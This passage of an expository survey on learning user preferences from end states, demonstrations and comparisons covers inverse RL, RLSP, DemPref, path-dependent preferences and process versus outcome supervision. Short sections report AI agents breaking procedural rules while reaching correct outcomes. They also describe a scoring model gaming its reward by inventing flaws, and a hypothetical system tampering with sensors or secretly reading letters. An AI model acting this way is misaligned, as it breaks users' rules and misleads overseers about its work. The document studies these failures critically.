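Suppose a user puts a mug on the near shelf, one step away, and not in the far cupboard, five steps away. Let $d$ be how many points better they find the mug on the shelf than in the cupboard, and let $w$ be the points they lose for each step. The shelf saves four steps, so if these are the only two options, the formula gives

$$P(\text{shelf})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+4w)}}$$

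A user who prefers the shelf by 2 points and doesn't mind walking ($d=2$, $w=0$) will use the shelf 88% of the time. So will a user who prefers the cupboard by 2 points but loses 1 point per step ($d=-2$, $w=1$). Watching the same choice a hundred times doesn't distinguish these users, because both are expected to use the shelf equally often.

The difference matters because the robot will do the walking. If the user prefers the cupboard and doesn't mind how long the robot takes, the robot should use the cupboard instead of copying the user.

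The robot can find out by asking the user which end state is better, the mug on the shelf or the mug in the cupboard. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand and the user picks the cupboard, the probability that they like the cupboard better rises to 88%. But the answer doesn't show how far they would be willing to walk to put the mug there.

We can infer more from the action and the answer together than from either alone. Someone who likes the cupboard better by 2 points but uses the shelf probably loses more than half a point per step, since otherwise the cupboard would be worth the four extra steps. Getting an exact figure requires an assumption about noise. Suppose the answers imply $d=-2$ and the actions imply $d+4w=2$. If the user is equally consistent when answering and acting, then $w=1$, so the cupboard is worth two steps to this user. If the user is twice as consistent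 when answering, it is worth only 1.3 steps.

Demonstrations can also separate the two explanations if the circumstances vary. When starting beside the cupboard, five steps from the shelf, a user who likes the shelf and doesn't mind walking still uses the shelf 88% of the time, while a user who likes the cupboard and dislikes walking almost never does.

Even the user's route is evidence of their preferences. Suppose there is also a three-step detour to the shelf. A user who doesn't mind walking would take the direct route 47% of the time and the detour just as often, while a user who dislikes walking would take the direct route 79% of the time. Seeing the user take the direct route therefore raises the probability that they dislike walking from 50% to 63%. This inference relies on the assumption that people who don't mind walking will take the detour as often as the direct route.

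### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every situation. Ng and colleagues (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a large class of them. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for states where a run ends, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

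where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is called potential shaping. Without discounting, it could mean gaining 5 points on entering the hallway and losing 5 on leaving it. The extra terms cancel along the way, so every trajectory from the same starting state changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, this is the only change that is safe without further knowledge of the environment.

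A robot that learns a shaped reward will therefore plan as well as one that learns the original. But someone who reads the learned rewards as a description of what the user likes may wrongly conclude that the user is fond of the hallway. A utility function over end states avoids this problem because it assigns the hallway a value only if the run ends there. End-state comparisons still leave a smaller ambiguity, in the zero point and scale of the utilities.

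*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when the environment is fixed and the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations determine the reward except for potential shaping and the rewards of events that have zero probability. A user can still judge a picture of an end state they can't demonstrate, such as the mug in a cupboard when they don't own one.

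That proof covers rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If the reward also depends on the action's outcome, demonstrations leave a more harmful ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues such ambiguities, including changes to the reward that leave each action's expected reward the same. For example, suppose a user who carries a mug delivers it 95% of the time and breaks it 5% of the time, and that leaving the mug in place scores 0.

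| | Mug delivered | Mug broken | Expected reward when the user carries it | Expected reward for a robot that breaks half its mugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with a cheap mug | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 5 |
| User with a treasured mug | 11 | −19 | 9.5 | −4 |

A user with a cheap mug and a user with a treasured one can behave identically, but a clumsy robot should carry only the cheap mug. Asking each user how strongly they prefer a mug left where it was to a broken one would reveal the difference, because only the owner of the treasured mug has a strong preference.

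### Beliefs, temptations and skill

So far, we have assumed that the user knows the situation and chooses sensibly apart from random slips, but real mistakes are often systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise may predict the smoking well but still be wrong about what the person values.

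Their main example is Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian cafe, comes to a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. This can happen when people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is $t$ steps away by $1+kt$. Suppose $k=1$, the cafe is worth 20 points and the donut shop 12. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe five, so their discounted values are $12/4=3$ and $20/6\approx3.3$, and Alice heads for the cafe. Two steps later the values are $12/2=6$ and $20/4=5$, so she stops for a donut.

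Evans and colleagues infer preferences, beliefs and biases together by searching for combinations that make the observed actions likely. In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. Their model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, whereas a model without biases inferred a preference for donuts. The same approach handles false beliefs. Someone who takes a long route to the cafe may be avoiding the donut shop, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop was closed. The researchers also asked 120 people to rate explanations for such routes. Participants rated temptation highest when the person taking the route knew which shops were open and had earlier favoured the cafe.

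This works because the researchers specify in advance which biases to consider. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. The paper splits a person into a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including their biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to match. For example, all of the following people put the mug on the shelf.

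| What the person wants | How they turn wants into actions |
|---|---|
| The mug on the shelf | They choose the best action |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a fixed habit, whatever they want |
| The mug anywhere except the shelf | They choose the worst action every time |

Preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't reliably identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Treating the behaviour as a fixed habit is among the simplest explanations, because the program needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account is longer because it has to describe both the person's preferences and their biases. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity also can't rule out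 that the person wants the opposite of what a sensible observer would infer. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one can make any explanation short.

This argument also applies to end-state answers, because answering is also behaviour. A user who always picks the desk they like less gives the same answers as a user with the opposite tastes who always picks the desk they like more. But we only have to assume that people who look at two desks usually pick the one they prefer. That is much easier to accept than the assumptions we need for demonstrations, about how well people plan, what they know about the cupboard and how good they are at carrying mugs.

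The question has to be asked in the right way to get this benefit.

| Other reason for using the shelf | When an end-state answer avoids it |
|---|---|
| The cupboard is further away | The user knows that the robot will do the carrying |
| The user wrongly thinks the cupboard is full | The user sees a picture of the mug in the cupboard |
| The user is in a hurry to sit down | The user answers at another time |
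| The user can't reach the cupboard | The user only has to recognise the better result |

The third condition is easy to overlook. Alice might still choose the donut shop if somebody asked her at its door. If both meals were a month away, hyperbolic discounting would hardly affect the comparison, so she would choose the cafe.

However, effort can be a legitimate reason to prefer the end state itself. A user may want the mug on the near shelf because it will be easier to fetch tomorrow, and the robot should respect that preference.

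### Preferences implicit in the state of the world

A robot can also learn from an end state without asking anyone to judge it. A home that people have lived in already reflects many of their preferences, including some they would never think to mention. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) use this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she has taken care not to break it.

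The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), treats the observed state $s_0$ as the end of a demonstration whose earlier steps are missing. Since the robot doesn't know what Alice did, it adds up the probabilities of every past that would have led to $s_0$:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

A version of the maximum-entropy model gives the probability of each past $\tau$ under the reward weights $\theta$. The program then looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable.

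Suppose there are four equally short ways across the room and one of them goes through the vase. The vase survives one crossing with probability 75% if Alice doesn't care about it, and almost certainly if she cares a lot. Starting from even odds, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares to 57% after one crossing and to 95% after ten. The robot learns little about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room looks the same whether or not she walked on it.

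Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other methods in small grid worlds. One followed only the instruction, one penalised any change to the features of the starting state, and one penalised actions that put other states out of reach. The table shows whether the robot did what Alice wanted.

| Task | Instruction alone | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
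| Reach a door without breaking a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, with no instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reach a door and keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Yes | With a small penalty | With a small penalty | Yes |
| The same, without mention of the train | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never passed | No | Yes | Yes | No |

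In the second task, the robot that penalised changes broke the train to stop it from moving. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, because the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted. In the apple task, the robot using RLSP saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more.

The inference fails in the last task because the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot gave the vase almost no weight and broke it. When the researchers specified only that Alice could have started anywhere, the robot's inference included pasts in which she would have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it.

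The robot also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been active. If it assumes she spent 100 steps collecting two apples, it concludes she doesn't want apples much. Assuming a long period does less harm to inferences about what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. All these tests used known dynamics and hand-chosen features.

RLSP has a bias towards the status quo. It treats the observed state as the result of Alice's efforts, so the reward it infers is likely to be highest in that state, and a robot that followed this reward alone would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the reward for the instruction, with a weight that they tuned for each method. The two rewards tend to conflict, because instructions usually ask for a change. A robot told to tidy a desk may find papers that have lain scattered for weeks and infer that the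 user likes them there, when the user may just have been busy. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell the user about such a conflict and ask. An end-state question would work well here, such as whether the user would rather have the papers left as they are or stacked.

### Simulating the past without listing it

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) sample pasts instead. Their method, Deep RLSP, repeats three steps:

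1. Starting from the observed state, the program simulates backwards. One learned model proposes the action that came just before, and another proposes the state before that action.
2. From the earlier state it arrives at, the program simulates forwards, using the policy that suits its current guess at the reward.
3. It raises the reward for features that are more common in the backward runs and lowers it for features that are more common in the forward runs.

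If the current guess is that the user wants the vase broken, the vase will break in the forward runs but stay intact in the backward runs, because those end in the observed state. The third step therefore raises the reward for an intact vase.

The researchers tested the method on simulated bodies that had to balance, run or hop. They trained an expert policy on the true reward and gave each method a single state from the expert's runs. One comparison method, AverageFeatures, rewarded states similar to the observed one without simulating the past. GAIL, a method for imitating demonstrations, also received the expert's action and the next state. The table gives the average score over three runs.

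| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Learning anything useful from one state is impressive, but the simple method, AverageFeatures, did better than Deep RLSP in three of the four tasks, and clearly better at running backwards. Simulating the past, as Deep RLSP does, helped with harder skills. Given one state of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned roughly the same skill, judging by the videos, while AverageFeatures learned nothing like it. GAIL also learned to balance, but on the front leg and head together, and its cheetah didn't move forwards very much.

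These states included the speed of every joint, so a single state shows a lot about how the body is moving. They came from the middle of continuous movements rather than the end of a task. A photograph of a tidy desk doesn't record motion, so we can conclude little from these results about how much a robot could infer from one. Lindner and colleagues also found the backward models hard to train, and they point out that several people usually affect the state of a room, while the method assumes only one person does.

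Most household systems that learn from users' own shelves work more like AverageFeatures, treating the arrangement they find as the one the user likes. This is reasonable when the user has just arranged the shelf for the robot to copy. If the shelf has filled up over several years, the robot should consider how it got that way or ask the user.

### What the rest of the trajectory adds

Ignoring the trajectory and judging only the end state avoids many of these confusions, but it also discards useful information, such as which roads the taxi drivers liked. A user who carries a full mug slowly and away from the laptop shows the robot how to carry it. But if the robot swings the mug over the keyboard without spilling anything, the desk looks the same afterwards, so the user's judgement of the end state can't reflect the near miss.

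A demonstration also shows that someone can reach the end state. A user who only judges pictures may approve one that the robot can't reproduce, such as a mug balanced on a narrow ledge where no gripper could place it. When the user guides the robot's own arm, the robot gets a sequence of movements that worked at least once and can start practising from it. If the user demonstrates with their own hands, there is weaker evidence that the robot can reach the end state, because it may be unable to copy the grip.

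Finally, a demonstration can contain more information than a comparison. Twenty steps with four possible actions each could in principle provide 40 bits, while the answer to a comparison provides at most one. Much of the 40 bits will be useless because it concerns details the user didn't care about or couldn't control. VICE-RAQ's users supplied photographs of finished tasks, which are like the last frames of demonstrations and omit the information in the earlier steps.

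### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. Its method, DemPref, first uses demonstrations to quickly narrow down which reward weights are plausible. It then asks the user to compare trajectories, choosing questions that eliminate as many of the remaining weights as possible. These comparisons also correct the demonstrations' mistakes.

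In three simulated tasks, a learner that started with one demonstration and then asked 10 comparison questions did as well as one that asked 30, 35 and 20 questions without a demonstration. One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 questions. This probably overstates the value of a demonstration, because the demonstrations came from an optimiser that knew the true reward. More demonstrations didn't always help. In the robot arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, starting with three gave worse results than starting with one.

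Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used both a system that learned from five demonstrations, which they gave by steering the arm from a keyboard, and DemPref, which learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and they preferred to use DemPref in future ($p=0.02$ for both).

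Part of the reason was that many participants struggled to steer the arm. The demonstrations also misled the learner because they showed that participants wanted to avoid the obstacle, but not how much they would give up to do so. In several cases, the learner put too much weight on avoiding it. When the obstacle stood closer to the robot in a new test, the robot made no attempt to reach the goal, because the learned penalty for getting near the obstacle outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

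Even so, participants didn't rate DemPref as significantly easier to use ($p=0.30$). The program took about 45 seconds to produce each question, or about 11 minutes for 15, and several people complained about the wait. One participant also found it hard to understand the point of the questions.

Starting from demonstrations can slow learning if the demonstrations were misleading, because the robot has to use its first few questions to correct what it wrongly inferred. Merker and colleagues avoid this by discarding what the robot inferred about features the user neglected, and by assuming that the weights of irrelevant features are near zero. In simulation, this improved on the usual way of starting from demonstrations by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains after a few questions.

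### The effort of demonstrating

Nobody seems to have compared end-state questions with demonstrations for the same amount of user effort, even in 2025 or 2026. DemPref's user study is similar, but its users compared trajectories rather than end states, and one of its two systems combined demonstrations with comparisons. The researchers also chose five demonstrations and 15 comparisons because these taught a simulated learner about equally well, not because they took people equally long. Merker and colleagues' workload comparison also used questions about trajectories, and different people tested each method.

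A fair test would give each user the same number of minutes with each method, including practice and waiting, and then have them judge desks the robot tidied in a new room. The result would probably depend on how people demonstrate. Steering an arm from a keyboard is slow and frustrating, so end-state questions should compare well with this method. Putting a mug away by hand takes a few seconds, about as long as answering a question, and the user may have planned to do it anyway.

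## Preferences about how a state is reached

A utility function over end states can't represent a path-dependent preference, which is about how the robot got there. The argument has three premises:

1. Two trajectories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, finish in the same end state $s$.
2. The user prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$.
3. A utility function represents the user only if it gives a higher number to whatever they prefer.

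A utility function over end states assigns both trajectories the same value, $u(s)$, so it can't represent a preference for one over the other. Asking for more judgements of end states doesn't help, because the user sees the same desk in both cases. Anyone who wants to keep the method has to show that one of the first two premises is false, or ask the user about more than the end state.

Suppose the user has promised a colleague that nobody will read the letters on the desk. The robot reads them while stacking them, deletes what it has read and tells no one. The desk ends at 111, just as it would have if the robot had left the letters unread. Many users would still mind, even if they expected no consequences. The method is supposed to learn what users want, so a designer can't dismiss this preference because it is inconvenient or because the user will never find out.

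A shortcut across a neighbour's lawn is a less clear case. The robot delivers a parcel to the doormat whether it crosses the lawn or keeps to the pavement. If the user objects to the flattened grass or the angry neighbour, the first premise is false, because both are part of the end state and the description left them out. If the grass has recovered and the neighbour was away, a user who still objects is objecting to the robot crossing without permission, which is a preference about the route.

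In the third case, the robot breaks a vase and replaces it with an identical one. If the user bought the vase in a supermarket last week, they have lost only its price, which a planner can count as an action cost. If it was their grandmother's, the replacement looks the same but isn't the vase they wanted. Here too we can say that the end states differ, since only one contains the grandmother's vase, although a photograph wouldn't show the difference.

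### Putting the history into the state

A designer can make the first premise false by adding the relevant history to the state. With the extra fact "the robot has read the letters", the two desks become different end states, and an ordinary utility function can rank them. Like any yes/no feature, this fact doubles the number of states but adds only one weight to an additive utility, so including it adds little complexity if the designer knows which facts matter.

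Recording the order of events takes many more states. If the robot never undoes a job, a state that lists the finished jobs in order has 16 possible values for three jobs, compared with 8 if the order is left out. For ten jobs it has 9,864,101, compared with 1,024. If the state records every change the robot made, with three possible changes per step, there are about 3.5 billion end states after 20 steps. Every trajectory then has its own end state, so judging an end state is the same as judging a trajectory.

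The user also has to study a record or watch a film, because a photograph doesn't show whether the robot read the letters. This uses up most of the time that judging a photograph would have saved. If the robot writes the record itself, it can leave out the broken promise, so the record has to come from something the robot can't edit, such as a separate camera.

AI agents that work with software usually leave detailed records, which researchers have checked against the rules the agents were given. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. They lacked a necessary permission in 164 runs, acted or wrote something without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88, with some runs counted more than once. The share of successful runs that broke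 a rule rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of these successes, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A user who judged only outcomes would choose Claude Opus 5, even if they also cared about the rules.

However, not every broken rule matters to the user. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got a perfect score for its final state and final message, and found violations in 48. One kind of violation was doing sums in the text instead of with the required calculator, as in "$248 + $259 = $507". The rule exists because the next sum might be wrong, but a user who saw that this one was right might not care.

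The designer also has to decide how heavily to penalize a violation. With an additive utility, a good enough result can outweigh a broken rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) objects to this trade-off and proposes gates that reject what it calls corrupt success, a correct final state reached by violating a mandatory constraint. A gate works like an infinite penalty, which is more appropriate when an agent breaches a patient's confidence than when it fails to use a calculator.

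### States, histories and rational choice

Economists often justify utility functions with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under this theorem, if a person's choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, then they always maximise the expected value of some utility function over outcomes. The theorem doesn't specify what an outcome is. It can be a state of the world at one moment or the world's whole history, so someone who cares about secretly broken promises can be rational.

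However, if outcomes can be whole histories, any behaviour counts as rational. For any rule about what to do next, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point each time the robot follows the rule and 0 otherwise. A robot that always follows the rule maximises this function. A robot that spends all day lifting a mug off its coaster and putting it back therefore maximises a utility function of this kind, and so does one that only twitches.

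The standard argument against cyclic preferences is also no longer convincing if outcomes are whole histories rather than end states. Someone who would pay a cent to swap desk A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A ends up with A again and three cents less. This person has wasted their money if only the final desk matters to them, but they may have wanted to make the swaps. AI Impacts, a research group, compares this to an airline that boasts of having "money pumped" a customer who isn't worried about it, presumably because the customer wanted to travel.

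This freedom makes it hard for a robot to learn from a user's answers. Suppose a user picks 110 over 011 on Monday and 011 over 110 on Tuesday. If the robot allows any utility function over histories, it can't infer that the user made a mistake, because the two choices belong to different histories. It also can't predict Wednesday's choice. The designer therefore needs to let utility depend on more than a single state but less than the whole history, for example on a short list of past events that might matter. The robot can ask the user when it's unclear whether an event belongs on the list.

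### Unstated subgoals

Users may leave out preferences about the route because they think the robot has no choice of route. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a plan to get to an art museum. The tourist also wants to visit the city centre, but doesn't know about the metro and expects to pass through the centre on the way. A robot that knows the metro map takes them underground, so they miss it.

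Their method looks for bottleneck states, which are states that every path from the start to the goal passes through. The robot and the user agree on the start, the goal and the possible states, but disagree about what actions lead to. The city centre can therefore be a bottleneck in the user's model and not in the robot's. An unstated subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's model that the user actually wants to visit. The robot looks for a suitable plan as follows:

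1. It lists models that the user might have. To test whether a state is a bottleneck in one of them, it assigns a reward to the goal and a larger penalty to the state. If the best policy still has a positive value, some path avoids the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck.
2. It collects the bottlenecks from all these models as candidate subgoals, and uses its own model to work out which combinations it can visit on the way to the goal.
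3. If it can visit all the candidates, it does so without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, it first asks about the candidates it can't reach at all. If the user wants one of these, no plan will do, and the robot stops asking. If not, it drops the candidate.
5. If it can reach each remaining candidate but can't visit them all in one trip, it plans further questions so as to ask as few as possible on average. It stops when it can visit every candidate still on the list, or when it knows that no plan will satisfy the user.

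The list of models in the first step can be infinite. Whether a state is a bottleneck depends on which results an action can have, not on how likely they are, so a finite number of simplified models covers every case.

Tulli and colleagues state a theorem that asking about unreachable candidates first minimises the expected number of questions. They argue that the robot has to ask about these candidates before it can approve any plan. This is convincing when a suitable plan exists, but the theorem doesn't seem to hold for all probabilities. Suppose the robot can pass either the port or the market but not both, and can't reach the bridge. The user wants the port with probability 90%, the market with probability 90% and the bridge with probability 10%, independently of each other. Starting with the bridge takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the port and then the market takes 2.09,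 because if the user wants both, the robot knows that no plan will do and can stop asking.

In tests on small grid worlds with 16 states, the method still asked only 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, while a robot that asked about every bottleneck asked 3.7 to 4.8. With 64 states, it asked 3.2 instead of 11.6 in three of the four worlds. In the fourth, made up of four connected rooms, both methods asked 3.2. Each setting had only three runs, and several of the differences on the smaller grids weren't statistically significant. Working out which candidates could be dropped took over five minutes with 64 states, so larger worlds will need a faster method.

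The researchers also showed two robots to 54 people and asked which they would buy. In one scenario, a user wanted to pass the port on the way to a museum and assumed the robot would have to take the ferry. In the other, a user wanted dark-roast coffee and assumed the robot couldn't reach the light roast. One robot asked about every possible location or action (22 questions for the tour and five for the coffee). The other asked a single question about the critical bottleneck. Overall, 68.5% of people chose the robot that asked one question ($p=0.009$). The preference was significant for the tour (20 of 28 people) but not for the coffee (17 of 26).

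This result isn't surprising, since most people would rather answer one question than 22. The participants' answers are more worrying, because the method assumes that users always answer correctly. Only 68.1% of their answers matched the best way to carry out the task, and on some questions almost no one's did. Tulli and colleagues take this as evidence that users' assumptions differ from what the robot can actually do. That supports their reason for asking users questions, but it also suggests that the robot can't assume every answer is correct.

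The method can also miss things that the user wants to avoid. Suppose the user thinks the neighbour's lawn is fenced off and that every route therefore passes through the gate. The gate is then a candidate subgoal. If it's open, the robot goes through it and probably stays off the lawn by luck. If it's locked, the robot asks whether it has to pass through the gate, the user truthfully says no, and the robot crosses the lawn.

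### Preferences about the order of events

In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) let the user compare sequences of events. In their example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The user most wants it to start with tulips and then pollinate at least one other kind of flower. Two goals rank below that, and the user can't rank them against each other. One is to pollinate two kinds but start with daisies or orchids, and the other is to pollinate only tulips. Pollinating nothing, only daisies or only orchids ranks last. The user prefers "tulips, then daisies" to "daisies, then tulips", even though both leave the same flowers pollinated.

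The learned preference is an automaton, a machine that reads events one at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states. Each internal state has a rank, and some ranks can be incomparable. This also puts history into the state, but the automaton keeps only the history that affects the ranking. However long the bee works, the automaton only has to distinguish about six situations, such as "nothing yet", "only tulips" and "tulips first, then something else".

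To find the automaton, the program starts with a tree that contains every sequence in the user's comparisons. It then merges branches wherever merging doesn't contradict an answer. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete in general, but Rahmani and Fu prove that their program finds the right one in polynomial time if the comparisons are varied enough to distinguish every pair of different internal states.

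That takes a lot of comparisons. With 100 random sequences, each compared with half of the others, the program found the right automaton in three of ten trials. With 200 sequences it succeeded in nine of ten, but this required roughly 10,000 comparisons, which would take a person about 11 hours at four seconds each. All the answers in the test were correct, and a single mistake could stop the program from merging two branches that belong together. Choosing the comparisons carefully should reduce the number needed, but Rahmani and Fu leave that for future work.

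### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also discourage harmful routes without asking the user about each one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily the robot can get from its current state $\tilde s$ to another state $s$:

$$R(\tilde s;s)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to reach the state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a state that the robot is certain to reach in three steps scores 0.73, and a state that it can never reach scores 0. The robot receives a penalty when its actions make other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, while moving a chair has little effect on how easily the robot can reach other states.

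This helps with irreversible damage, but less with the three cases above. A robot loses little reachability by breaking a vase it can easily replace or damaging a lawn that will recover. The penalty also works badly if the state records everything the robot has done, because every action is then irreversible and penalised. For example, once the robot has picked up a mug, it can never return to a state in which it has never picked one up.

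### Judging outcomes and judging steps

Developers of language models face a similar choice. When a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, developers can reward it for the answer (outcome supervision) or for each step (process supervision). Judging the steps can be useful because the user cares about them, as when a student wants to learn from the solution, or because they are evidence about a result that is hard to check.

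The research organisation Ought argues for process supervision mainly for the second reason. For some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over 30 years, nobody can wait for the outcome. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought also argues that a capable system may learn to make outcomes look good when they aren't, for example by tampering with the sensors that measure them, which judging only the end state wouldn't reveal.

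Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure of performance, and that this approach has beaten more structured systems in vision and language. A developer who supervises a system's steps may therefore lose to a competitor who doesn't.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on school maths problems and found that the choice affected the models' reasoning more than their final answers. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of answers wrong, and a model trained to imitate people's written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among the correct answers, however, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

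Uesato and colleagues also trained a separate reward model to predict from each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed more with people's labels for the steps than with the answer labels it had been trained on, perhaps because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Using this model as the reward reduced wrong steps to 5.5%, close to the 3.8% from training with step labels. A model can therefore learn something about the process from outcome labels when good steps usually lead to good outcomes. This wouldn't work for the letters, because reading them doesn't affect the desk.

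*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found a larger advantage for step labels. Reward models trained on step labels picked a correct solution out of 500 more often than reward models trained on outcomes. Checking only final answers rewards solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a small model rewarded for correct answers on 40 kinds of task. The researchers measured whether cutting the model's reasoning short changed its answer, and whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Accuracy improved with training, but the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Adding both measures to the reward corrected these declines without reducing accuracy.

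A judge can also be right for the wrong reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs by rewarding it with another model's scores for the whole proof. They noticed that the scoring model could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing flaws. They therefore trained a third model to check whether the reported flaws were real. This raised the average quality of the scoring model's analyses, as rated by the third model, from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores stayed equally accurate, so checking only the scores would have missed the improvement.

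### How many examples outcome supervision needs

Outcome supervision seems to need far more data, because the learner has to work out which steps earned the reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the difference can be fairly small. They consider a learner that has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and knows only the total reward of each. It looks for step rewards that add up to these totals, and then uses them as if somebody had supplied them. With high probability, its error in predicting the value of a new policy $\pi$ is at most about

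$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data.

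When many trajectories pass through the same states, it is hard for the learner to get the totals right with the wrong step rewards. Overrating early steps and underrating later ones could give the right total for one trajectory, but the same beginning occurs with many different endings, so those errors would leave the total wrong for another.

To see why the coverage assumption is important, suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one state and two actions, and the recorded policy chose at random. A new policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often as the recorded policy did, so $C=2$. But it produces its one trajectory about a million times as often. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision depended on this much larger number, which the theorem replaces with $C$.

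For a language model that writes one token at a time, this advantage mostly disappears. Its state is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure then essentially becomes the trajectory measure.

Their result also allows a gap that grows as a power of the number of steps, which can be large. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), step labels reduced the number of examples needed by a measured factor of about 6.7 on a task with 20-step chains of reasoning. The paper gives a factor of about 21.7 for 100 steps.

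When the learner gathers its own data by trial and error, the gap between outcome feedback and step-by-step feedback can be much larger. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that outcome feedback is still efficient under a similar coverage condition, if the candidate functions are rich enough. But they construct a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on $d$ unknown numbers, where the number of trials needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with feedback on each step but exponentially in $d$ with only the total reward.

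In all these theorems, an outcome is the total of the step rewards, not a judgement of the end state. If the user takes off 5 points for reading the letters, the total must include that deduction, and only someone who knows the robot read them can report it. A user who sees only the tidy desk will give the same score whether or not the robot read the letters, so the robot won't learn to leave them alone, however many desks the user judges.

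## When people misjudge an end state

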